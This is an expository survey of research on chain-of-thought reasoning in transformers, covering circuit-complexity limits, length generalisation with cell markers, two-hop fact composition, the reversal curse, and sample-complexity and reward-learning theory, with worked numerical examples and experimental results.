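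As in the proof about copying, the program can use only a fixed number of counts and a few recent symbols from the input. Ten counts on an input of length n have about n^10 possible combinations. Each combination determines the whole chain, even one of a billion tokens, and therefore the answer. A circuit can compute the counts with majority gates and look up the answer in a table of about n^10 rows. The circuit's designer can fill in the table beforehand, so the circuit never has to produce the chain.

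A transformer can still follow five objects by writing out their order after each move. But if TC0 ≠ NC1, the idealised learner from the theory of length generalisation will keep failing at some lengths greater than those of the written chains it was trained on. Kraus and colleagues proved this for learned absolute encodings and for networks without positional encodings, and expect the same of rotary encodings and ALiBi.

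Two obstacles are responsible. The first is repeated copying. To write the 40th order, the model has to find the 40th move in the input, and it can't do this by matching symbols because the same moves occur many times. The second is finding the latest value of a cell. If the chain records that cell 3 became 0, then 1, then 0, counting gives two 0s and one 1, the same as for 0, 0, 1, where the latest value is 1. Pérez and colleagues' network overcomes both obstacles with exact arithmetic on positions, but the idealised learner penalises extra precision and so does not learn such a method.

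### Markers and records of changes

Kraus and colleagues remove the first obstacle by giving every cell its own marker token. The input 1011 becomes

1 c1 0 c2 1 c3 1 c4

and the model can find a cell by its marker, which never stands for any other cell. They remove the second by recording changes instead of values. Suppose cell 3 starts with a 1 and the chain contains the records 1→0, 0→1 and 1→0, in any order. For each symbol, the program takes 1 if the cell started with it and 0 if not, adds the number of changes to that symbol and subtracts the number of changes from it. For the symbol 1 this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and for the symbol 0 it gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. Exactly one symbol always has a total of 1, and this is the current value.

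Each machine step takes four tokens, which are the state, the marker of the current cell, a separator and the change. Steps 6 to 8 of the adding machine would read:

- carry, c4, separator, 1→0
- carry, c3, separator, 1→0
- carry, c2, separator, 0→1

At the separator, the program counts the earlier changes with the same marker, works out the current symbol and applies the machine's rule. The next marker is the same one or one of its two neighbours, so the program only has to compare markers, regardless of which ones they are. If a rule changes nothing, the model writes "keep".

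With markers, the program can make a separate count for every cell, so it can retrieve more information from longer inputs. The lookup table in the TC0 proof would then no longer have polynomial size. Kraus and colleagues proved that such programs can simulate every Turing machine, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. The idealised learner therefore generalises to longer inputs on any computable problem if the supply of markers is unlimited.

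Parity is in TC0, so it needs no markers, but the format of the chain still matters. The usual chain writes the running parity after every bit, so the model has to track its position in a string of repeated symbols. The better chain starts with "even" and adds one token for each 1, so 1101 gives even, odd, even, odd. The model only has to alternate between the two tokens and stop when it has written one more token than there are ones.

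### Trained networks and prompted models

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer networks with 25 million parameters on chains for parity, logical formulas and swaps of five objects. The training problems had up to 30 or up to 50 symbols or operations, and the test problems were up to twice as long. On parity, networks using the format that records only changes generalised to twice the training length, while those using the usual format failed. On formulas, markers clearly improved results. On swaps, networks trained up to length 30 generalised to about 1.7 times that length with markers, and further with both markers and change records. Only one run generalised when training on swaps went up to length 50, and they suspect that the networks needed more training.

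The results for each format come from the best three training runs, chosen partly by accuracy on longer problems, so ordinary runs may do worse. The errors are more informative. In a version of the swap task with only two kinds of object, markers greatly reduced copying mistakes. Networks with markers alone still failed on long problems, mostly by updating the state wrongly. Change records kept these errors rare. Each remedy thus reduced the kind of error that the theory says it should.

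They also gave Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B five worked examples in the prompt and tested them on 100 problems at each of five lengths from 10 to 30, with ordinary numbers as markers. The markers generally improved accuracy on both formulas and swaps, and helped more as the problems got longer. Without markers, the models sometimes did worse than guessing on the longer problems because they stopped following the required format. In the formula task, the numbers also indicated the order of evaluation and which results each operation needed, so part of the gain may come from not having to work out the formula's structure.

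In another test, the three models had to give the final values of several variables after a short program, without writing any steps. All three did much better when each change had a comment such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". The comments add only the old values, which are already in the program, so this result is better evidence that the format itself helps.

### What universality implies about a trained model

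Turing completeness concerns what a transformer can compute with suitable weights, so it does not determine what training will find. The proofs by Pérez, Merrill and their colleagues do not involve training. Kraus and colleagues' guarantee covers training, but only for the idealised learner, and nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like it.

Someone must also have a procedure for the problem already and write out its steps in the right format. The network does not discover the procedure itself, but it keeps following it on longer inputs.

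The barrier for a finite vocabulary applies only to a single network handling inputs of every length, so it doesn't rule out one that does well at twice or even a hundred times its training length. A real model has a finite context window, and a window of N tokens needs at most N/2 markers, which could be ordinary tokens in its vocabulary. Choosing the markers is easy for a tape or a list of swaps, but much harder for a legal argument or a word problem, where it is often unclear what would count as a cell.

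## Combining facts that were never seen together

A model can also fail at a question that needs little calculation, such as "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but perhaps no page combines the two facts. Answering takes two lookups, which a few layers can perform for an input of any length. Some theories therefore look for the cause of such failures in the training data instead of the architecture.

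### A chain of three variables

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the fact that training data are local, meaning that a text usually mentions things that are closely connected. A model can learn those connections directly, but it has to chain them to relate things that are further apart.

Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables. A is "yes" half the time, B agrees with A 90% of the time, and C agrees with B 90% of the time. Some training texts mention A and B, others mention B and C, and none mentions A and C. If A is "yes", C can be "yes" because B agreed with A and C agreed with B, or because both disagreed. The probability is

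0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model could do this sum internally, but its training loss never depends on what it predicts for C given A. When it guesses directly, it therefore predicts the overall frequency of C, 0.5.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a general version for a chain of variables in which each training text contains two neighbouring variables. They consider the predictor that minimises the usual loss plus a term that pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities.

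1. For neighbours, both terms apply, and the best prediction is a mixture of the true probability and an equal split.
2. For variables further apart, the training texts provide no examples. Only the second term applies, so the best prediction is an equal split.
3. Chaining the predictions for neighbours also gives a mixture, with some weight λ between 0 and 1 on the true probability.
4. The error of the chained estimate is therefore 1 − λ times the error of the direct guess.

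If each learned prediction in the example is 90% truth and 10% equal split, 0.9 becomes 0.86 and the estimate through B is 0.76. The error is 0.06, compared with 0.32 for the direct guess.

The theorem is about data, not transformers, because its predictor can be any function. It does not link the prediction for A and C to the other two predictions, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all three. Trained transformers also predict the target's overall frequency rather than equal probabilities for its values, and Prystawski and colleagues do not explain why.

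Their experiments used random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with 100 links. They trained a 33-million-parameter transformer on a million samples from one network. Each sample gave the values of variables near a central one, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. The researchers then asked the model to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other, either directly or after writing the values of other variables that it chose itself. Each chain of written values uses only one value for each intermediate variable, so the researchers averaged the estimates from ten chains. These averages were more accurate than direct estimates, but averages of only one or two chains were less accurate.

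Writing out intermediate values helped little when each training sample contained almost all the variables. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model mostly returned overall frequencies, because it had learned no reliable connections to chain. The model needed no intermediate steps for pairs of variables that did occur together. But a model that learned distant relationships directly from complete samples needed about 650 million tokens to match the accuracy that a model using local samples and written values reached after 200 million.

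### When a likely answer displaces the right one

Overall frequencies also affect tasks in which the input completely determines the answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces several errors on such tasks to the way language models are trained, by predicting the next word of ordinary text. One of its tests uses rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both.

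Probability theory explains the pattern if the network reads the letters imperfectly. In rot-13, "gerl" stands for "trey", a three in a card game, and "gurl" stands for "they". Suppose the network's reading of "gerl" favours "trey" by 100 to 1, but "they" is 10,000 times as common in text. Combined, these give odds of 100 to 1 for "they". Weighing the evidence this way causes few mistakes on ordinary text but many on ciphers with unusual messages. The reported figures are for a model from 2023, and a stronger model that reads the letters more reliably should depend less on how common the answer is.

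### Two facts in a single pass

In the theorem about chains, a direct guess fails because training never rewards the right answer. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested what happens when training does reward some two-step answers. They made up 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". An eight-layer transformer learned all 40,000 facts and also trained on about 274,000 two-step conclusions, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". These conclusions drew on only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

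After 14,000 steps the network fitted its training data but got at most 9% of new two-step questions right. With about 50 times as much training, it correctly answered nearly all of those that combined facts from the 95%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. Its accuracy on questions that combined two facts from the other 5% stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

To see how the network worked, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal vector with the vector from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. The network looks up Barack's wife in the lower layers and Michelle's birth year in the upper layers. It needs a second copy of her birth year in the upper layers because it has already passed the lower ones by the time it finds Michelle.

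This explains both results. A network that memorises every conclusion has to store about 314,000 items, while one that chains facts needs at most two copies of 40,000 facts. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the smaller solution. As expected, generalisation came sooner when there were more conclusions per fact, and at a fixed ratio the total amount of data made no difference. But nothing in training pushes the network to store a second copy of a fact in the upper layers if that fact is never used as a second step, so the facts that occurred only on their own were missing from the layers where the network needed them.

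Comparisons do not have this problem. To decide which of two people is older, the network can look up both ages at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so one copy of each fact is enough. After long training, the network could also compare entities whose facts had appeared in training only individually.

Wang and colleagues suggested letting layers share weights, so that the network can look up facts in the same store twice. A version of this improved their results, but sharing alone may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that both a standard transformer and a looped one, which reuses the same layers, answered almost none of the questions whose linking entity occurred in no two-step training example. Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that pass the linking entity to the second loop as an input token.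 Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when they were trained only on answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined, even though they could still recall both facts.

### Newly learned and well-known facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried similar questions on pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models on facts about fictional people, for instance that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also trained the models on two-step questions about 450 other people. On questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well when they wrote out the steps but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

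The order in which a network stores its facts does not seem to be the only cause. If the two facts were stored at random depths, the first would be below the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the first kind of fact only in the lower layers and the second only in the layers above them, but this did not help either. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the linking entity correctly but that their higher layers do not use it.

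The same models did much better when one of the facts was already well known. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language without intermediate steps. They also succeeded when both new facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A plausible reason is that a well-known fact appears in many contexts in ordinary text, including as the second step of a longer inference, while each new fact appeared in a few fixed forms in the fine-tuning texts.

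Tests on well-known facts have the opposite weakness, because a model may have read the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can get this right by association, because her name often occurs near "United States". The researchers therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer may have occurred together in training.

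Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that connect unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
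| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four steps, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. This gain fits the theory of blank tokens. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so any response that contained reasoning was counted as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went unnoticed. Opus 4 did not have this problem and still scored about three times as high as GPT-4 on two-step questions.

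Scale probably explains part of the improvement. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. All of them were at least 99% accurate when asked directly for a person's birth year. When they first had to identify an intermediate person, only the largest transformers got about half the answers right, and most models were close to guessing. With 500 tokens of background text in the prompt, even the largest lost most of their advantage. The ability to combine facts without writing out the steps therefore seems to develop late, and it is unreliable when it first appears.

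### Facts learned in one direction

A model can know that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and still be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model learns "A is B" without learning "B is A". Its main experiment, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes it, fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When the models were given the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

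The usual explanation is that training on one direction barely changes the weights that matter for the other. Take a simple network that scores answer b to prompt a as x_a · M y_b, where x_a and y_b are vectors of length 1 and M is a matrix of trained weights. A training step on "A is B" adds roughly a multiple of x_A y_Bᵀ to M, which raises the score of B as an answer to A by that multiple. The score of A as an answer to B changes by only

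(x_A · x_B) × (y_A · y_B)

times as much. For random vectors with 1,000 entries, each of the two products is typically about 0.03 in size. The reverse score therefore changes by about a thousandth as much, and is as likely to fall as to rise. In a real transformer the two directions pass through many layers, and the vectors are not random, so this is a simplified picture.

If the explanation is right, a model that learns to predict in both directions should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. GLM answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with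 the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved accuracy on reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order, even in trillions of tokens.

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) reports that models have no trouble with the reverse when "A is B" is in the prompt. The post also responds to Andrew Mayne, who argued that the curse is not real. Mayne did not repeat the experiments with invented people, and a model may be able to reverse a real fact because its training data contained the fact in both orders.

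### Whether written steps go beyond the training data

In the experiments on local data, written steps combined relationships that the model had learned separately. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that this ability is fragile, and that a chain of thought works only on problems close to those in training. Their theorem bounds the average error on test questions by

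training error + 2BΔ + B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how different the test questions are from the training questions, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they do not overlap at all. But at Δ = 1 the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it allows anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a model fails on new kinds of question.

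Zhao and colleagues trained models on strings of letters with two operations, rot-13 and one that moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. Models that had practised three of the four ordered pairs of operations got only 0.01% of problems with the fourth pair right. They wrote the first step correctly and then gave a wrong answer, apparently because they followed a pair they had practised. But when models had practised the two different operations in only one order, they wrote the wrong intermediate step for the other order and still got the right answer, because both orders give the same result.

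A model trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters. But a model quickly learned the missing pair even when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, objected that a network of about 600,000 parameters cannot support conclusions about large models. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, he adds that the task gives the model no chance to try an approach and abandon it, and that people also reason badly outside their own field. The objection about size is weaker now that Zhao and colleagues have also trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, with similar results. A more serious weakness is that three pairs of operations are very few examples for learning that operations can be combined freely, because memorising three separate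 procedures fits such data just as well.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used more varied training data and got very different results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sequences of six symbols with five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. At each step the model wrote out the current sequence and the remaining operations. A model trained on three-step and five-step problems solved 90% of nine-step problems, compared with 6% for one trained without written steps. The model could not have memorised every nine-step series of operations, since there are nearly two million. In another test, one operation appeared in training only in single-step examples. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

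*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. A chain of thought replaces one question with a series of others, so success depends on whether those are familiar. A model that has practised only one-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can find 7 × 26 by working out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. Every step is within its training data, even though the original question is not. The drawback is that an early mistake changes all the later questions. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to such mistakes.

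Liang and colleagues likewise proved that the error on a long problem is at most proportional to the sum of the errors on its steps, plus a further term if the steps differ from those in training. Their results suggest that this term matters. A model trained only on three-step problems solved 99.3% of new three-step problems. At the same error rate per step, it would have solved 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved 79%. A likely reason is that the list of remaining operations was longer than any in training, which made even the single steps unfamiliar. Accuracy also fell when the written steps left out information needed for the next step. When Liang and colleagues removed the current sequence and the remaining operations, accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

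## Learning from worked steps or from correct answers alone

A model can learn a step-by-step procedure from worked examples that show every step, from final answers alone, or by attempting problems and receiving a reward whenever its answer is right. Learning theorists have worked out how many examples a learner needs in the first two cases and have studied which steps training reinforces in the third.

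Much of this work uses the framework in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025). A next-token generator is a function that takes a text and returns one token. Running it T' times, adding each new token to the text, produces a chain of T' tokens that ends with the answer. The learner starts with a class of possible generators, such as all transformers of a given size, and one member of that class has produced all the training examples. Each example contains a prompt and either the whole chain or only its last token. In either case, the learner must predict the answers to new prompts from the same source.

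### Counting examples

The sample complexity is the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source of the prompts and whichever generator in the class is the right one. If the class is finite, a short argument gives an upper limit. Take a generator that answers more than 1% of prompts wrongly. It agrees with one random example less than 99% of the time, and with m examples less than 0.99^m of the time. If there are |F| generators, the chance that any bad one fits all m examples is therefore below |F| × 0.99^m. In general, about

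(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for a learner that picks any generator that fits them.

A Turing machine with three states, on a tape of zeros, ones and blanks, can meet nine combinations of state and symbol. In each it has 18 possible responses, because it chooses one of three next states, writes a 0 or a 1, and moves left, moves right or stays. There are therefore 18^9, or about 200 billion, such machines. The number of final answers needed to learn one of them depends on the natural logarithm of this count, which is only 26, so about 3,000 answers are enough for an error of 1% with 99% confidence, even if the machine runs for a million steps. But a learner that has only the answers may have to run billions of machines to find one that fits, while a learner that has the steps can read off the machine's responses one by one.

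Counting does not work for infinite classes, such as networks whose weights can be any real number. For these classes, theorists use the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some member of the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t" shatter any single number. They do not shatter any pair, such as 3 and 7, because no such rule gives yes for the smaller number and no for the larger. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many of them.

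On a shattered set, the labels of some inputs give no information about the labels of the others, so the learner can only guess those. A class of VC dimension d therefore needs (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, and that many are also enough.

### The bounds for a transformer

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that the VC dimension of a transformer with L layers and W weights, reading T tokens, is at most about LW log(TW). They also constructed transformers that reach about LW log(TW/L), so the bound is nearly exact.

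The proof of the upper bound counts the possible results of the binary tests inside the network. Some tests check whether an entry in the feed-forward part is negative, and others check which of two positions has the higher attention score. Once all the results are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights. Each head compares about T² pairs of positions for each of its T queries, so N inputs produce at most about N × W × T³ comparisons per layer. A classical theorem limits how many combinations of results W weights can produce, and the logarithm of that limit is roughly W times the logarithm of the number of tests. Shattering N inputs requires 2^N different outcomes, so N can't be much larger than LW log(TW). The length T appears only inside the logarithm because it affects only the number of tests.

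For the lower bound, suppose eight positions in the text hold the strings 000 to 111. If the network's weights store the number 5, an attention head can look up the string 101, which sets the labels of three inputs to yes, no and yes. In a text of T tokens, one lookup sets about log₂ T labels. With L lookups in a row for each of about W groups of inputs, the network can set about LW log T labels independently.

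When the examples include a chain of T' tokens, the number of examples needed is about

LW log((T + T')W) / ε

leaving aside a factor of log(1/ε). Any network in the class that reproduces every step of the training examples achieves this. Yang and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound for all methods that learn from such chains. In the worst case, then, no cleverer use of the steps would save many examples.

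The table shows how slowly the requirement grows for a network with a million weights and prompts of 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens in the chain | ln((T + T')W) | Examples needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the answer) | 20.7 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 | 25.3 | 1.22 |
| 10,000,000 | 29.9 | 1.44 |

A chain of ten million tokens requires only 40% more examples than a chain of a thousand. But each example, including its prompt, is about 5,000 times as long, so there is about 7,000 times as much text to process.

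The bound is less useful for predicting how many examples a real network needs. With 12 layers, chains of 1,000 tokens, an error of 1% and a constant factor of 1, it gives 26 billion. But real weights have limited precision. A network with W weights of 16 bits can be set in at most 2^(16W) ways, so the counting argument gives about 11W/ε examples for an error of ε, or 1.1 billion here. That limit does not depend on the length of the chain, and it holds even if the learner sees only the answers. The construction behind the lower bound packs L addresses into a single number, which takes about 144 bits for 12 layers and 2,000 tokens. The growth with length therefore probably comes from assuming exact arithmetic and does not apply to networks that people actually train. If steps help such networks, it must be because they carry more information per example or make the right weights easier to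 find.

### What the answers leave out

With unlimited precision, learning from answers alone can take far more examples than learning from worked steps. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, describe a class of generators that each contain an infinite string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of that string, the generator writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. The VC dimension of this class is 1.

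Suppose the string starts with 1,000 zeros, each prompt consists of between 1 and 1,000 zeros, and the chain has 1,000 tokens. The answer to a prompt of k zeros is bit number k + 1,000, so the answers to different prompts are unrelated. After 99 random examples with answers only, the learner has not seen about 91% of the prompts, and guessing on those gives an overall error of about 45%. A learner that also sees the chains needs only the chain for the longest prompt so far, because it contains the answers to all shorter prompts. A new prompt is longer than all 99 earlier ones at most 1% of the time.

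Joshi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed VC dimension, the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone grows at most in proportion to the length of the chain. Hanneke and colleagues showed that almost any slower rate of growth also occurs for some class. When the steps are visible, Joshi and colleagues proved an upper bound that grows with the logarithm of the length, and Hanneke and colleagues proved one that does not depend on the length but has a constant that can be very large. Li (2026) then showed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that learning to get an entire chain right takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to get one next token right.

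This is surprising, since one wrong token spoils the chain. The clearest explanation is in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026). The method trains several generators on random resamples of the data, requires each generator to reproduce every step in its sample, and chooses each token by majority vote. A single generator may be right at almost every step and still make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, which introduces a factor of log T' for some classes. But different generators tend to err at different steps, so the majority is usually right at all of them. For 99% confidence, 18 generators are enough for a chain of 1,000 tokens and 28 for a million. Li's method would be impractical, because it builds an enormous graph for every new prompt.

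These results treat the generator's VC dimension as fixed. The VC dimension of an exact transformer grows with the length of the text it reads, so the logarithm remains in the transformer bound.

The steps also reduce the computation needed for learning, which Joshi and colleagues consider perhaps their biggest advantage. They studied a generator that takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and writes 1 if the sum is at least some threshold. When the training examples include the steps, finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly. When they include only the answers, about d² examples contain enough information to learn from, however many steps there are. But no fast algorithm can learn from the answers alone unless certain constant-depth threshold circuits are easy to learn, which would contradict standard cryptographic assumptions.

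Joshi and colleagues also constructed a class of generators that can simulate any Turing machine. With this class, the number of examples needed to learn a program depends mainly on the program's length, and training on worked steps takes time polynomial in the program's running time.

### How much the steps reveal

Both the worst-case bounds and the classical ones have ε in the denominator, because they treat an example with steps as if it only showed whether the whole output was right. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how quickly the steps expose a wrong procedure. For each procedure in the class whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, take the probability that it matches the right procedure on both the steps and the answer of a random problem. The CoT information is

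the smallest value of −ln(probability of a match)

over all these procedures. About (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) divided by this quantity is enough examples.

Suppose a wrong procedure for long addition gives the wrong answer on 1% of problems but writes a wrong step on half of them. Ten examples that show only answers will all be consistent with it about 90% of the time. If the examples also show the steps, this happens about once in 1,000 times. If every wrong procedure in the class is at least this easy to detect, the CoT information is ln 2, or 0.69, instead of 0.01. Learning the three-state machines would then take about 45 examples instead of 3,000.

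If the steps are the same for right and wrong procedures, the CoT information is only about ε, and the steps don't reduce the number of training examples needed. The lower bound of Yang, Srebro and Li depends on such a case. Their network writes out a long table that is identical whatever the correct labels are, and the hidden information that determines the labels affects only the last token. The steps people would write are probably much more informative.

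Altabaa and colleagues also proved lower bounds in terms of CoT information, and their simulations with small automata and repeated threshold rules closely matched their predictions. But CoT information is hard to calculate before the learning has succeeded, because it depends on the right procedure and on the distribution of problems.

### Tasks that a simple learner cannot learn from answers

Some tasks are impossible for a particular kind of learner, however many answers it gets. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, consider a transformer that learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their network runs gradient descent internally to fit a weighted combination of K fixed features of the input for each step of the task.

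Their example is parity over a hidden subset of n bits. K features can't approximate all 2^n of these uncorrelated functions. If B limits the size of the weights, the worst-case error is at least

1/2 − B√(K / 2^n)

which approaches 1/2 as n grows, no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

Writing out one intermediate step removes the obstacle. The learner first copies the string, replacing every bit outside the subset with 0, and then takes the parity of the result. If the subset is positions 1, 2 and 4, 01111 becomes 01010, which has even parity. The copying step is easy to fit, and the last step is the same function for every subset, so one suitable feature is enough for it.

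The task is unlearnable from answers alone only for learners with fixed features; other methods can find the hidden subset. When designing worked steps, the theorem mainly supports breaking up the hardest one, because for a fixed number of steps, that step determines how many examples the learner needs.

Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Given 100 examples of ten-bit strings in which only four bits affected the answer, it was right 54% of the time without the masking step and 94% with it. When all ten bits affected the answer, it did no better than guessing, with or without the step. In another test, the model had to infer a series of eight arithmetic operations from ten examples. It succeeded 56% of the time when the examples showed the result of every operation, and 16% when the largest step combined two operations.

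### When steps hurt

Breaking a task into more steps creates more chances for mistakes, and each mistake can change the later questions. Zhang and colleagues split the total error into two parts. The first is the error on the last question when all the earlier steps are right. The second is the error caused by the model's own earlier answers leading it to a different last question.

How much that second source of error grows depends on two numbers. The first, φ, is how strongly the model's answer changes when the question changes slightly. The second, δ (unrelated to the confidence level above), is how strongly the next question changes when earlier questions and answers do. If δ is at most 1, the original discrepancy can grow over K steps by a factor of up to

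1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

With 20 steps, this is about 8.6 if φδ = 0.9, 19 if φδ = 1, and about 155 if φδ = 1.2. If δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even when φδ is below 1, because a mistake in one question can pass to the next without going through the model's answers. If these sensitivities have no limit, a model whose answers are always extremely close to correct can still end up as wrong as possible.

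The theory requires a measure of distance between questions. Numbers have a natural one, but it is less clear what would count as a slightly wrong step in a legal argument. The theory also assumes that the rule for choosing the next question is given, whereas a language model has to learn that rule too.

Steps in a prompt can hurt performance even when they are correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, study a theoretical language model that infers its task from the examples in its prompt. Examples with steps work at least as well as examples without them on average across tasks, but they can work worse on particular tasks if the steps are not informative enough. An experiment on an artificial task confirmed this.

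### Rewarding only the answer

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learn partly from rewards. The model writes a chain of thought, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the choices in successful chains more likely. Nobody has to write out or grade the steps. But the reward does not identify which steps led to the success, and a chain with mistakes can still reach the right answer.

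Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this with a simplified model. Pretraining has supplied a fixed set of skills, each of which produces a definite next token from the text so far. At every step the model picks one skill at random, according to its current probabilities, and training changes only those probabilities. The task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step is

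ρ = P(correct answer if the model picks the skill) / P(correct answer if it picks another)

They proved that training on successful chains makes the skill more likely, on average, exactly when ρ is above 1. Suppose the model picks a skill half the time, and succeeds 60% of the time with it and 40% without it. Then ρ is 1.5. The skill occurs in 60% of the successful chains, so imitating those chains raises its probability.

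If the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, training finds the right sequence of skills. The number of updates needed grows in proportion to 1 + 1/α and, up to a logarithmic factor, to the square of the chain's length. Training also takes more updates when the model starts with a lower probability of picking the right skills.

Parity shows how α can become tiny. The model goes through d bits and decides for each whether to include it in the total. If any decision is wrong, the final answer is right half the time. A correct decision about one bit therefore helps only if all the others are also correct, and with random initial choices α is 1/2^(d−1). For three bits, the chance of a right answer is 5/8 after a correct decision and 1/2 after a wrong one. For 32 bits, the two chances differ by less than one in four billion, which is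 far too little to detect in practice.

Most reasoning problems are probably easier. Suppose each wrong step independently leaves a chance λ that the answer is still right. Then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ, however long the chain is. With λ = 1/2, picking the right skill always doubles the chance of success.

However, the theorem counts updates, not attempts. The simplified training procedure repeats each problem until the model gets a correct answer. If λ is 1/2 and the model starts with an even chance of picking the right skill at each of 50 steps, it succeeds about once in 1.8 million attempts. If it starts with a 95% chance at each step, it succeeds 28% of the time. Rewarding correct answers is therefore practical mainly for problems the model can already solve sometimes.

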